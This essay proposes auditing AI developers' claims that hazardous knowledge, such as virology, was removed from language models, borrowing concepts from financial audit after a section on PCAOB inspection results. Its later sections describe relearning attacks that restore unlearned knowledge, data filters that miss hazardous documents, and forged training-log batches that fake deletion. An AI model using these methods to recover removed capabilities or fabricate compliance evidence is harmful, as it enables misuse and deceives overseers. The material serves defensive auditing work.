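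Several of the common deficiencies that the PCAOB describes concern controls that auditors left untested or tested badly:

- One team tested controls partway through the year and did nothing afterwards, not even ask questions, to find out whether they still worked at year-end.
- Teams at smaller companies did not identify and test controls over the risk that one person could prepare and post accounting entries without anyone's approval.
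- A team tested a control that used computer-generated reports, but did not test the controls over whether those reports were accurate and complete.
- In some audits, a manager's review of an estimate was the control, and the team did not evaluate what the manager had done to check the assumptions.

In the last two cases, evidence that somebody carried out the control means little more than the clerk's initials on the invoice.

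Such failures can affect both opinions in an integrated audit. In 2024, PCAOB staff criticised firms' quality control systems for not providing reasonable assurance that their auditors would test controls properly. Control testing was also one of the areas where the board most often judged that firms had not fixed earlier problems.

The published Part I.A rates combine these findings with others, such as poor testing of the accounts themselves, so they do not measure the share of audits in which control reliance failed.

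### The fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate

The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the market value of listed US companies. According to PCAOB figures, the firms' combined Part I.A deficiency rate was 26% in the 2023 inspections and 20% in the 2024 inspections. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports a rate of 8% for the 2025 inspections. This matches the results for each firm in Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, which add up to 20 deficient audits out of 256, or 7.8%.

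| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% | 20 of 256 |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |

The firms attribute the improvement to better audits. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and Deloitte points to its use of AI alongside human judgement. The PCAOB's staff had attributed the improvement in 2024 to factors including more in-person work, more training for junior staff and closer supervision.

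The profession also argues that a deficiency rarely means investors received wrong figures. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed at the six firms in 2025 led to a restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 39 of those audits, so at least 38 deficient audits had not led to a restatement.

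The audit risk model would predict this if most of the accounts were sound before the audit. It is weaker evidence that the auditors did enough work. A restatement requires somebody to discover an error, and an auditor can skip necessary tests without a restatement following if the accounts happen to be sound.

George Kramer, who had spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, questioned the fall in the Big Four's inspection deficiency rate from 20% to 8% in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a September post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. He puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. He would have found a smaller fall plausible. Extending the earlier trend gives a rate of 14% or 17% for 2025, depending on whether the calculation includes 2022.

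Those odds make random variation unlikely, but the cause could still be better audits, a different selection of audits or more lenient inspections. Kramer suspects leniency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The PCAOB had published a staff study of the 2024 improvement, but Kramer found no such explanation for the larger one in 2025.

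Kramer also cites the dates on the reports. The PCAOB dated all four of the previous year's reports 26 February 2025. In 2026, it dated the Deloitte and KPMG reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Kramer suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings that its staff had proposed, or persuaded the SEC to overturn them. He thinks they more likely persuaded the board, because an SEC review would normally have led the PCAOB to publish a redacted report in the meantime, and none appeared.

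Kramer admits that this involves "piling one speculation on top of another", because the process is confidential. The dates also only partly fit his suspicion. EY had the latest report and the largest improvement, but Deloitte's rate fell to 5% too, and its report was one of the first two. The draft reports would be much better evidence. The firms may show these to their clients' audit committees (the board members who oversee the audit), and Kramer urges the committees to ask which findings disappeared before publication.

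### Why the rates do not describe audits in general

At the firms it inspects every year, the PCAOB chose about three quarters of the audits it reviewed between 2022 and 2024 because they seemed risky, and only about a fifth at random. Its focus also changes from year to year, and in 2024 it included regional banks and companies involved in mergers.

Suppose a firm performs 200 risky audits, of which 20% are deficient, and 800 ordinary ones, of which 5% are deficient. Overall, 8% of its audits are deficient. If inspectors review 48 risky audits and 16 ordinary ones, they should expect to find deficiencies in about 16% of them. If they review 32 of each the next year, the expected rate falls to 12.5%, even though audit quality has not changed.

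A fixed correction to the published deficiency rate would not remove the effect of risk-based selection, because that effect can change from year to year. The PCAOB expected Part I.A deficiencies in about 19% of the randomly selected audits in 2024, compared with 37% of the risk-based selections. A year earlier, the rates were 39% and 40%. Even a random selection of audits would not give the full rate, because inspectors review only parts of each audit and may miss deficiencies elsewhere.

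Auditors also change their work when they expect an inspection. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises an experiment with 182 experienced auditors. The auditors planned more hours for accounts they thought inspectors would examine, even when the risk of misstatement had not changed, and took hours away from other accounts. If auditors do the same in practice, the deficiency rate could fall in the accounts that inspectors usually examine while work on the other accounts gets worse.

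Expecting an inspection can also have good effects. According to the University of Kansas' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model*, a team including Wilkins estimated the likelihood of inspection for more than 20,000 company-years between 2010 and 2019, and found that auditors were more likely to report material weaknesses in controls where that likelihood was higher.

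The PCAOB also reviews parts of audits that it has seldom examined, to make its choices harder to predict. It found deficiencies in 10% of these areas in 2024, down from 15% in 2023, which suggests that the improvement that year extended beyond the accounts auditors expected inspectors to choose. Later years may be harder to compare, because the new board plans to focus on each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits.

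## Stating the unlearning claim and rating its inherent risk

Accounting rules tell auditors what each line of the accounts should mean. An AI auditor has no such rules for interpreting a claim like "we removed the model's knowledge of dangerous virology." The claim doesn't specify which facts are gone, who should be unable to extract them, or how much effort that person may use. The auditor needs these answers before testing, because a developer who could supply them afterward could explain away almost any result. The definitions below are a proposal.

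### The five parts of a removal claim

A testable claim names the knowledge, the model version, the access a user has, the effort allowed to recover the knowledge, and a comparison that decides what counts as success. A developer might claim, for example, that version 3.2 of its model, which anyone can download, gives no more correct answers about 40 listed virology techniques than a model of the same design that never trained on them. The claim might add that this holds even after a user trains the model further on 100 million tokens of related text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

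The list of techniques is necessary because "virology" also includes harmless knowledge, such as how to wash your hands. The list also makes clear that the claim is about a capability, not the influence of particular documents.

The version matters because developers often release compressed copies, which store each parameter less precisely so the model can run on cheaper hardware. Compression changes the parameters and might bring back the removed knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested its unlearned model at two levels of compression, and the model still gave none of the removed answers. A developer who has not run such a test should limit the claim to the uncompressed version.

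Users can have different kinds of access to a model. A chat user can only send text. A customer of a fine-tuning service can train the model further on text they choose, but the developer keeps the parameters. If the developer releases open weights, users have the parameters and can change anything. The biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra and her team tested several such models, and in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) she calls removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost".

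The claim should also cover documents that users supply. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on data without text about biological threats. The models lacked this knowledge but answered questions about it well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Given this result, a claim that the model lacks the knowledge could still be true, but a claim that a user with a search tool cannot get answers from it would be false.

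An attacker's effort includes at least computing and data. The heaviest attack by O'Brien and colleagues trained the model for a further 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. They don't consider this a large amount, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expect good training text to be harder to get, and note that one set of hazardous-knowledge data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A claim that limits only the attacker's computing may therefore leave out their main expense.

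The comparison with a model never trained on the subject is needed because enough training will teach the subject to any model. If a model answers virology questions after a user trains it on virology papers, the knowledge may have survived the removal or it may be new, and the comparison helps to tell which. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained several unlearned models again on the removed text. Its own method resisted recovery better than three older ones, but less well than a model retrained without the text.

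*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison without further training. Its model stores what it learns from the Harry Potter books in a component that the developer can switch off. The researchers measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. With the component on, the model had a lower loss on the books than a model retrained without them, so it had learned from the books. With the component off, the two models' losses matched.

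For the largest models, training a copy without the removed data may be too expensive, since *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports that a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An auditor could instead train the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others. Facts that return without appearing in the new text probably came from the old parameters. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) measures recovery on held-out facts in this way. It also compares methods at nearly the same starting accuracy, because a rise from 25% to 45% leaves the user with the same accuracy as a rise from 35% to 45%, even though the first rise is twice as large.

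A developer may prefer to compare its model with existing ones. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described training the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers then compared it with other companies' open models and with closed ones. This method specifies the access, the effort and the comparison, but it measures whether the release adds to the danger from existing models, so a model could pass without having lost any knowledge.

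### Counting what remains

With the claim fixed, the main terms of a financial audit have counterparts:

| Financial audit | Removal audit |
|---|---|
| Population | All the facts and tasks that the claim covers |
| Item | One fact or task, with an answer that an expert can mark |
| Error | An item that a user can recover with the stated access and effort, but could not get from the comparison model |
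| Tolerable rate | The highest share of recoverable items that the auditor can accept |
| Material misstatement | Material residual knowledge: remaining knowledge large or dangerous enough to make the claim false |

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a public list of items. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The benchmark cost more than $200,000.

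A correct answer to one of these questions is weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is $a = k + 0.25(1-k)$, so

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

By this formula, 46% accuracy corresponds to residual knowledge of 28% of the answers. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second set of 1,076 questions that never presents the options side by side. An auditor who used the original questions could report material residual knowledge in a model that had only learned to choose long answers.

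Materiality depends on what the remaining knowledge lets somebody do. RAND's Guerra points out that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, because the attacker must still obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent. She also says that nobody can easily test the risk from end to end, so experts have to judge which items would remove a real obstacle. A fact that any search engine supplies would rarely do so, but a fix for a step where beginners usually fail might. As with materiality in accounts, experts should make this judgement before the results are in, when nobody yet knows which answer would be convenient.

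### Where knowledge differs from money

Errors in money can be added up. If 5% of a $10 million account is wrong, the total error is $500,000, wherever the errors occur. Recovered knowledge can't be totaled this way, because its value depends on which items are recovered. Suppose a user can recover 20 of the 1,000 items on a list. That is 2%, well within a tolerable rate of 5%, and the user gains little if the items are scattered background facts. But if they are the 20 steps of one dangerous procedure, the user has the whole procedure.

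A removal method that misses one laboratory protocol is likely to miss all its steps, so the surviving items come in clusters. If each item instead had an independent 2% chance of surviving, the probability that all 20 steps of a given procedure survived would be about $10^{-34}$. A single surviving step can also matter if the other 19 are in textbooks.

Removal claims therefore need two limits. The tolerable rate could apply to ordinary items, and a limit of zero to a short list of complete procedures and critical steps. The auditor would test everything on the list instead of sampling it, as auditors do with a debt large enough to be material by itself.

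Recovering one item can also bring back others, whereas one false invoice does not make the next one false. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that further training on hazardous text from either biology or cybersecurity also restored forgotten knowledge in the other. An unlearning claim about one subject may therefore fail because a user trains the model on another.

The larger difficulty is that there is no complete record of knowledge to sample from. Somebody has to write the list of items, and a subject missing from it cannot be selected, just as a debt recorded at zero cannot enter a monetary unit sample. The public list has a deliberate gap because Li and colleagues removed sensitive information before publishing it. An auditor could look for other gaps by picking passages from specialist papers and checking whether the list covers them, much as auditors look for missing sales by starting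 from a source other than the recorded sales. A clean sample of any size still supports a conclusion only about what is on the list.

### What inherent risk means for a removal method

For a removal claim, inherent risk is the chance, before considering any of the developer's checks, that the chosen method leaves material residual knowledge. The rating therefore depends partly on the developer's choices, such as whether to use unlearning or to filter the content out of the data before training.

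Filtering resembles the vault that Leslie counted under inherent risk, because it prevents the problem instead of detecting it. An auditor could also treat the filter as a control, but should not count it twice. In this proposal, the filter belongs to inherent risk, and the developer's checks for documents it missed belong to control risk.

### Unlearning after training and filtering before it

By 2024, researchers had good reason to doubt unlearning applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers, including one from that year by Deeb and Roger, in which further training reversed existing safeguards within a few hundred steps. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly measure how much better filtering does.

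RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced along with their questions, is a common method for comparison. It trains the finished model so that hazardous text produces internal signals close to a random pattern, while other text produces much the same signals as before. O'Brien and colleagues used a related method, circuit breaking, which also scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text.

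They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of all documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related papers, over ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

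Three other studies measured how many tokens of further training a model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on the removed subject. They used ordinary biology or medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested two data filters on a small model trained on Wikipedia. The weaker filter removed only biology articles, and the stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also tested a method that steers what the model learns from biology text into a few parameters, which the developer later sets to zero.

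Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing whole documents with removing individual medical tokens. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their procedure takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

| Study | Largest model | Further training to undo RMU | To undo document filtering | To undo the most resistant method |
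|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | 13 million tokens | 85 million (weak filter) or 92 million (strict) | 92 million (strict filter or dedicated parameters) |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Baseline | 1.5 times the baseline | 13 times the baseline (token removal) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 0.15 million tokens, on a filtered model | 0.10 million | 2.09 million (suppression during training) |

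Filtering beat RMU in the first two studies. The third does not contradict them, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered. In their results, RMU added little to the filter.

Token counts do not transfer from one model to another. Undoing the weak filter in the first study took 850 times as many tokens as undoing the filter in the third, although the third model was larger. The studies differ in subject, training data and attack, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the training settings that recovered each model fastest. A developer therefore cannot cite "85 million tokens" as the strength of filtering in general, though an auditor can still learn from the ranking within a study.

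The attack eventually defeated every method in the third study. Even the suppressed model took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the text in its original training. When the attack ended, that model was still worse than the filtered one on medical questions, so matching an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers may not restore every ability. Outside language models, the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found filtering effective and selective in models of proteins, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

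### Why a good first score proves little

Tests run before any further training can wrongly rank how hard unlearning methods are to undo. In the largest models Glarou and Jaggi tested, RMU lowered performance on medical questions more than suppression did, yet suppression took nearly 14 times as much training to undo. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), the method that stopped the model from producing the target words soonest was substantially easier to reverse than the other two.

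*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same pattern in several language models. In one of them, RMU had pushed accuracy on the hazardous questions close to chance, and an auditor who relied on that score would have accepted the unlearning claim. Further training then brought back 28 percentage points. With four options per question, that gain corresponds to recovering about 37% of the answers and guessing the rest.

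However, a rise in accuracy on hazardous questions does not always mean that hazardous knowledge has returned. Another method in the same paper had damaged a model so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26%. Further training raised that accuracy to 55% and increased the score on hazardous questions by 17 points. The researchers concluded that the training had partly repaired the model. Auditors need to test general questions as well as hazardous ones to distinguish such repair from a return of hazardous knowledge.

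*Unlearning That Lasts* provides the best evidence for unlearning after training. Its researchers removed facts on five topics, retrained the model on two of them and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 after 1,000. With a rival method designed to withstand such retraining, the score went back up to 58% in the paper's relearning tests. So unlearning after training does not have to fail quickly. But 9 of 60 is 15%, three times a tolerable rate of 5%, which is too high unless a model never trained on those facts could answer nearly as many.

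Methods with a mathematical guarantee may deserve more credit. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) found much less trace of the removed data after such methods than after heuristic ones, though they tested on images and Shakespeare rather than hazardous knowledge. The guarantee also covers only the influence of specified data, not a capability.

### Spread and overlap

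A filter works best when a few recognisable documents contain the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering works for precise scientific facts but not for toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. But facts can also be scattered across documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such phrases or discard a lot of harmless text with them.

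Errors in the filter make this worse. Shilov and colleagues report that one filter for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant documents. It removed just over 8% of the training data, but only 44% of what it removed was relevant. At these rates, filtering 100 million documents would discard about 4.5 million harmless ones and miss about 70,000 relevant ones. In their own experiment with English and Spanish stories, the benefit of filtering out Spanish fell quickly when even a small part of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

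Overlap with permitted knowledge also gives developers a reason to remove less of the target. If a developer wants the model to remain good at medicine, the more virology shares with medicine, the more virology is likely to remain. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that filtering a subject with both harmful and harmless uses also removes the harmless ones. After RMU, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model had a loss 1.13 higher than an unfiltered model's on biology questions but only 0.16 higher on general questions, so a broad test would hardly have shown the damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* gives the same warning about safe knowledge close to the boundary.

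Such damage does not make a removal claim false, but it gives the developer a commercial reason to choose a milder setting for the next version. An auditor should therefore ask which setting the released model used rather than assume it matches the one in the developer's research paper.

### Open weights and accidental recovery

Once a developer releases the parameters, it cannot recall them or enforce later restrictions. The attacker can also make unlimited attempts and keep the most successful one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on more examples than earlier studies had, but they acknowledge that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on what the strongest attack could recover.

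Users may also restore knowledge by accident. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that regained some biosecurity knowledge after training on general-purpose text. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models regained none of the knowledge.

Researchers disagree about which fine-tuning text is likely to restore removed knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* found that a small number of related samples fully restored it, but unrelated samples did not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that text with a similar sentence structure restored more than text on the same topic. In one of its tests, text with a similar structure needed only a few steps to recover knowledge, while text on the same topic recovered none after many. The studies used different models and methods, so both results may be right. The disagreement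 makes a developer's list of "safe" fine-tuning topics poor audit evidence that customers cannot undo the removal.

### Setting the rating

Inherent risk depends on the claim, so the same model can deserve a low rating for a claim about chat users and the maximum for a claim about people who download it. The ratings below are starting points based on the evidence above.

| Method and claim | Starting point for inherent risk |
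|---|---|
| Unlearning after training, with open weights or a fine-tuning service | Maximum |
| Unlearning after training, chat only | Maximum, unless the method has a good record against varied questions and attacks |
| Filtering, with open weights | Maximum, unless tests on comparable models went well beyond the effort in the claim |
| Filtering of a narrow subject, chat only, without search tools | Below the maximum if the developer can estimate what the filter missed |
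| Full retraining without named records, with a claim only about those records | Low if the developer also found the copies |

The maximum rating is also right when the claim omits one of its five parts, or when nobody has tested the method on a similar subject and the subject is either widely spread or overlaps heavily with permitted knowledge. As in a financial audit, a maximum rating means that evidence is lacking, not that failure is certain.

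To justify a specific lower figure, an auditor would need a record of comparable removals. If a method left no material residual knowledge in any of $n$ independent cases, the highest failure rate still consistent with that record at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Five clean cases support an inherent risk of about 45%, ten support 26%, and getting below 10% takes 29. The cases must come from other models, because the auditor uses tests of the released model later in the equation and should not count them twice. They must also involve the same method, a similar subject and the same access, and the record must include any failures. Published experiments supply only a few such cases for any one method, and most concern harmless substitutes.

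A developer could build a longer record on small models, which are cheap to train, but the results might overstate how well the method works on larger ones. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to recover, and that RMU weakened faster with size than filtering did. A clean record at 100 million parameters would therefore be weak evidence about RMU in a model a thousand times larger, unless the developer also showed how the results changed with model size.

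## Rating a developer's unlearning controls

For a removal claim, control risk is the chance that material residual knowledge gets past the developer's own checks before release. As in a financial audit, the auditor keeps it at 1.0 until they have evidence that those checks are well designed and worked for this release.

Six controls matter for most claims. The developer lists the knowledge to remove, filters the training data, runs the removal with settings it has validated, has an independent team evaluate the result, confirms that the released model is the one the team tested, and approves later changes. A developer may skip filtering if it unlearns after training, or skip a separate removal run if it filters.

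### The list of knowledge to remove

Every later control depends on the list. If it omits a family of toxins, the model can keep its knowledge of them even if the filter and the evaluation both work perfectly. A developer might also shorten the list after a disappointing test.

To test the design, the auditor can ask an outside specialist who has not seen the developer's list to write down 50 items that the claim should cover. If the developer's list has only 40 of them, the auditor looks for what the missing ten have in common. To test operation, the auditor compares the dated versions of the list with the versions the filtering and evaluation teams used, and finds out who approved each deletion from the list. The specialist's list is the stronger evidence, because the version history can be in order even when the developer's list is incomplete.

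### Finding what a filter missed

The filter's strength already counts towards inherent risk, so control risk concerns only the developer's checks that the filter ran on all the data and that little got past it.

A filter can fail for mundane reasons, such as when somebody adds a data source after the filtering, or when the program crashes on some files and the next program passes them on unchecked. The auditor can look for these failures by reconciling the counts. The number of documents that entered the filter should equal the number it removed plus the number it kept, and the training run should have read only the documents it kept. A computer can compare every file, so the auditor does not need a sample.

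Hazardous documents among the kept ones are much harder to find. If one kept document in 100,000 is hazardous, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains any is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{60} \approx 0.0006,$$

or 0.06%. For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 documents, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. Sixty clean invoices can justify relying on a clerk, but 60 clean documents show only that fewer than about 5% of the kept documents are hazardous. In a collection of 100 million, that could be almost 5 million documents.

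Planting documents is more efficient because every planted document tests the filter, whereas nearly all the randomly chosen documents were harmless. The auditor mixes 60 hazardous documents into the raw data and counts how many the filter removes. If it removes them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that the filter's miss rate is below about 4.9%, as with a clean attribute sample of 60.

The result holds only if the planted documents resemble the real ones. Suppose nine tenths of the hazardous documents are research papers and the rest are forum posts that use slang names for the chemicals. A filter that looks for technical terms might catch every paper and no posts, missing 10% of the hazardous documents. If the auditor plants 60 papers, the filter removes them all and the auditor wrongly puts the miss rate below 5%. The filter would have only a 0.2% chance of removing all 60 if the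 auditor drew them from the true mixture.

Auditors rarely know the true mixture of documents, so it is safer to plant about 60 of each important kind, such as papers, posts, translations and badly scanned pages. They should keep the selection secret from the filter's engineers, who could otherwise write a rule for each document, and remove any planted documents the filter misses before training starts.

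An auditor who plants the documents in the raw data is testing the filter, so the result belongs to inherent risk. To assess control risk, the auditor has to plant them in the filtered data, which tests whatever the developer uses to check the filter, perhaps a second program or a team of reviewers.

The auditor can also search the raw data for real hazardous documents, using a different method from the filter's. If the search finds 400 and the filter had removed 392 of them, the filter's estimated catch rate is 98%. This avoids the question of whether planted documents are realistic. But a search that uses technical terms similar to the filter's will miss the same forum posts as the filter. The evidence is strongest when people who did not build the filter design both the search and the planted set.

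Even a low miss rate can leave many documents behind. In the earlier example of a biology filter applied to 100 million documents, a 5% miss rate would leave about 175,000 relevant ones.

### Too few removal runs to sample

A clerk may match thousands of invoices a year, but a developer may carry out only four removal runs. Even if all four followed the procedure, the deviation rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence, and the auditor cannot enlarge the sample because there are no more runs. The claim also concerns only the run behind the released model, so the auditor should re-perform that run.

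To test the control's design, the auditor asks whether the developer validated the exact unlearning settings on a comparable model. To test its operation, the auditor checks whether staff applied those settings correctly. They may have used a milder setting to protect the model's general performance, stopped early, or started from the wrong checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters). A signed record is weak evidence of correct operation, and a settings file that matches the validated settings is better. The strongest evidence comes from repeating the removal from the saved checkpoint and comparing the result with the model the developer plans to release.

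The two results will differ slightly even if everyone was honest, because computers round numbers, the order of addition affects the rounding, and the software may choose a different order each time (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*). The auditor can measure this noise by repeating a few steps several times, then set the tolerance just above it.

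For a filtered model, however, the removal is the training run itself, which may be far too expensive to repeat. The auditor can re-run parts of it instead. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a procedure in which the trainer divides the run into short segments and saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each. The trainer then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoints, which makes it impractical to alter them later without detection. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the verifier will re-run. If the trainer fabricated a share $s$ of the segments and the verifier re-runs $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is at least

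$$1 - (1 - s)^k.$$

An auditor who checks 59 segments has a 95% chance of catching a run in which 5% of segments are fabricated. If only one segment in 1,000 is fabricated, the chance is about 6%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the procedure on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Checking the segments of one run took under 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model to judge whether the submitted run's statistics looked normal. None of the statistical checks they tried could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine statistics, so an auditor of a large model would probably do better to use that computation to re-run segments.

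This method requires the developer to save and fingerprint checkpoints during training. An auditor who arrives after the run has ended may find that the developer kept too few checkpoints, so they have to agree on the procedure before training starts.

### Whether a training log can prove deletion

Re-running segments of training shows that the recorded data lead from one recorded checkpoint to the next. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that this cannot prove the model never trained on a particular record.

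At each training step, the computer takes a batch of records, works out how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce almost the same average. A developer who has to delete a record could therefore leave the model and its checkpoints unchanged, find every step that used the record, and replace the batch in the log with another that gives almost the same average. Each step would still look plausible, and the record would no longer appear in the log.

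Large batches make this easier. Let $g$ be the average change from a batch of $b$ records, $\mu$ its expected value, and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of the change from a single record. By Chebyshev's inequality,

$$P(\lVert g - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

As $b$ grows, almost every batch produces a change close to $\mu$, so almost any batch can replace another. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the forged steps produced parameters about $10^{-6}$ away from the recorded ones.

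"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither a model's parameters nor its training log can prove deletion, because training with or without the record could have produced both. A developer's only auditable claim is that it used a particular algorithm. To support that claim, the developer needs a procedure that would remove the record's influence and evidence that it carried out the procedure correctly. A financial auditor tests the same two things in any control, its design and its operation.

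Later work suggests that the threat is less serious in practice. Even an error of $10^{-6}$ can reveal a forgery if the noise in an honest repetition is much smaller. Suliman and colleagues measured both and found that the errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger than the noise, so an auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of the noise would usually catch them. The theoretical analysis in *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) shows that data able to reproduce a given step within a tight tolerance are extremely rare. A forger would therefore need unusual data that a statistical test might detect.

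These results do not rule out a better attack, and Thudi and colleagues expected an arms race between forgers and verifiers. Replacing one record in a batch of 1,000 changes the average by only a thousandth of the difference between the two records' effects. The auditor's margin is therefore probably smallest when the developer must delete a single record, and larger when it must delete a whole subject.

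A dishonest developer could also retrain the model on batches chosen to imitate the deleted data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) points out that a cryptographic proof that the computer performed the recorded computation does not by itself prevent this. The auditor can make it much harder by first having the developer commit to a list of permitted data, and then using a random number to set the batch order.

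*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) does not accept that only the algorithm is auditable. It agrees that comparisons with a retrained model generally cannot be audited, but proposes a criterion, based on the model's outputs, that an auditor could check statistically.

The argument is also much weaker for claims about capability. Suppose the same parameters could have come from training with or without three virology manuals. The model's capabilities are the same in either case, and an auditor can test them. Evidence about the process is indispensable for checking a claim that the developer deleted the manuals' influence, but even with a perfect log, the auditor would still need to test the model to check a claim that it cannot help someone make a pathogen.

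### Repeating a method on small models

An auditor can partly make up for the shortage of real removal runs by repeating the method on small models. Sarmasarkar and colleagues did this in July 2026. They divided a set of records into batches, included a random half of the batches in a model's training data, and then had the trained model unlearn that half. They then tried to guess from the finished model which batches it had trained on. If the unlearning had worked, their guesses would have been no better than chance.

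They converted the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. In the simplest form of the definition, no test result can be more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely for the unlearned model as for a model that never saw the records, or the other way round. The two models are indistinguishable when $\varepsilon$ is 0. The factor is 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 148 when it is 5. The table gives the bounds for images deleted at random and for text from Shakespeare.

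| Method | Formal guarantee | Bound for images | Bound for Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with added noise and limits on the parameters | Yes | About 0 | Not tested |
| One large correction based on the curvature of the loss | Only for simpler models | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the remaining data | No | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Training to predict the deleted data worse | No | 79.5 | 0.17 |

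The curvature method has the highest bound, even though its inventors proved a guarantee for it, because their proof assumes that the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), which isn't true of neural networks. An auditor could find this problem in a design test by comparing the proof's assumptions with the developer's model. Repeating the run would only confirm that the developer had carried out the method correctly.

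A high bound is strong evidence that unlearning failed, but a low bound is weaker evidence that it worked, because the guesser may just have been poor. The noise method had a bound of about 0 even at settings where its guarantee allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000. Sarmasarkar and colleagues raise the possibility of a weak test, and they found a much smaller gap between the guarantee and the bound in simpler problems, where both are easier to calculate. The 0.17 in the last row could likewise reflect either good unlearning or a weak test.

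Their results also show that simple checks by developers can mislead. When the deleted images came from largely separate categories, accuracy on them fell to about 2.5% for one method even though its bound was above 80, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have passed that model.

Each heuristic method took 60 rounds of training and unlearning, which is feasible only for small models. The test also measures the influence of training records, not hazardous capability. A method's general record belongs to inherent risk, but an auditor can use a test like this to judge control risk by asking whether the developer's own validation would have caught the same failures.

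### An evaluation that can stop a release

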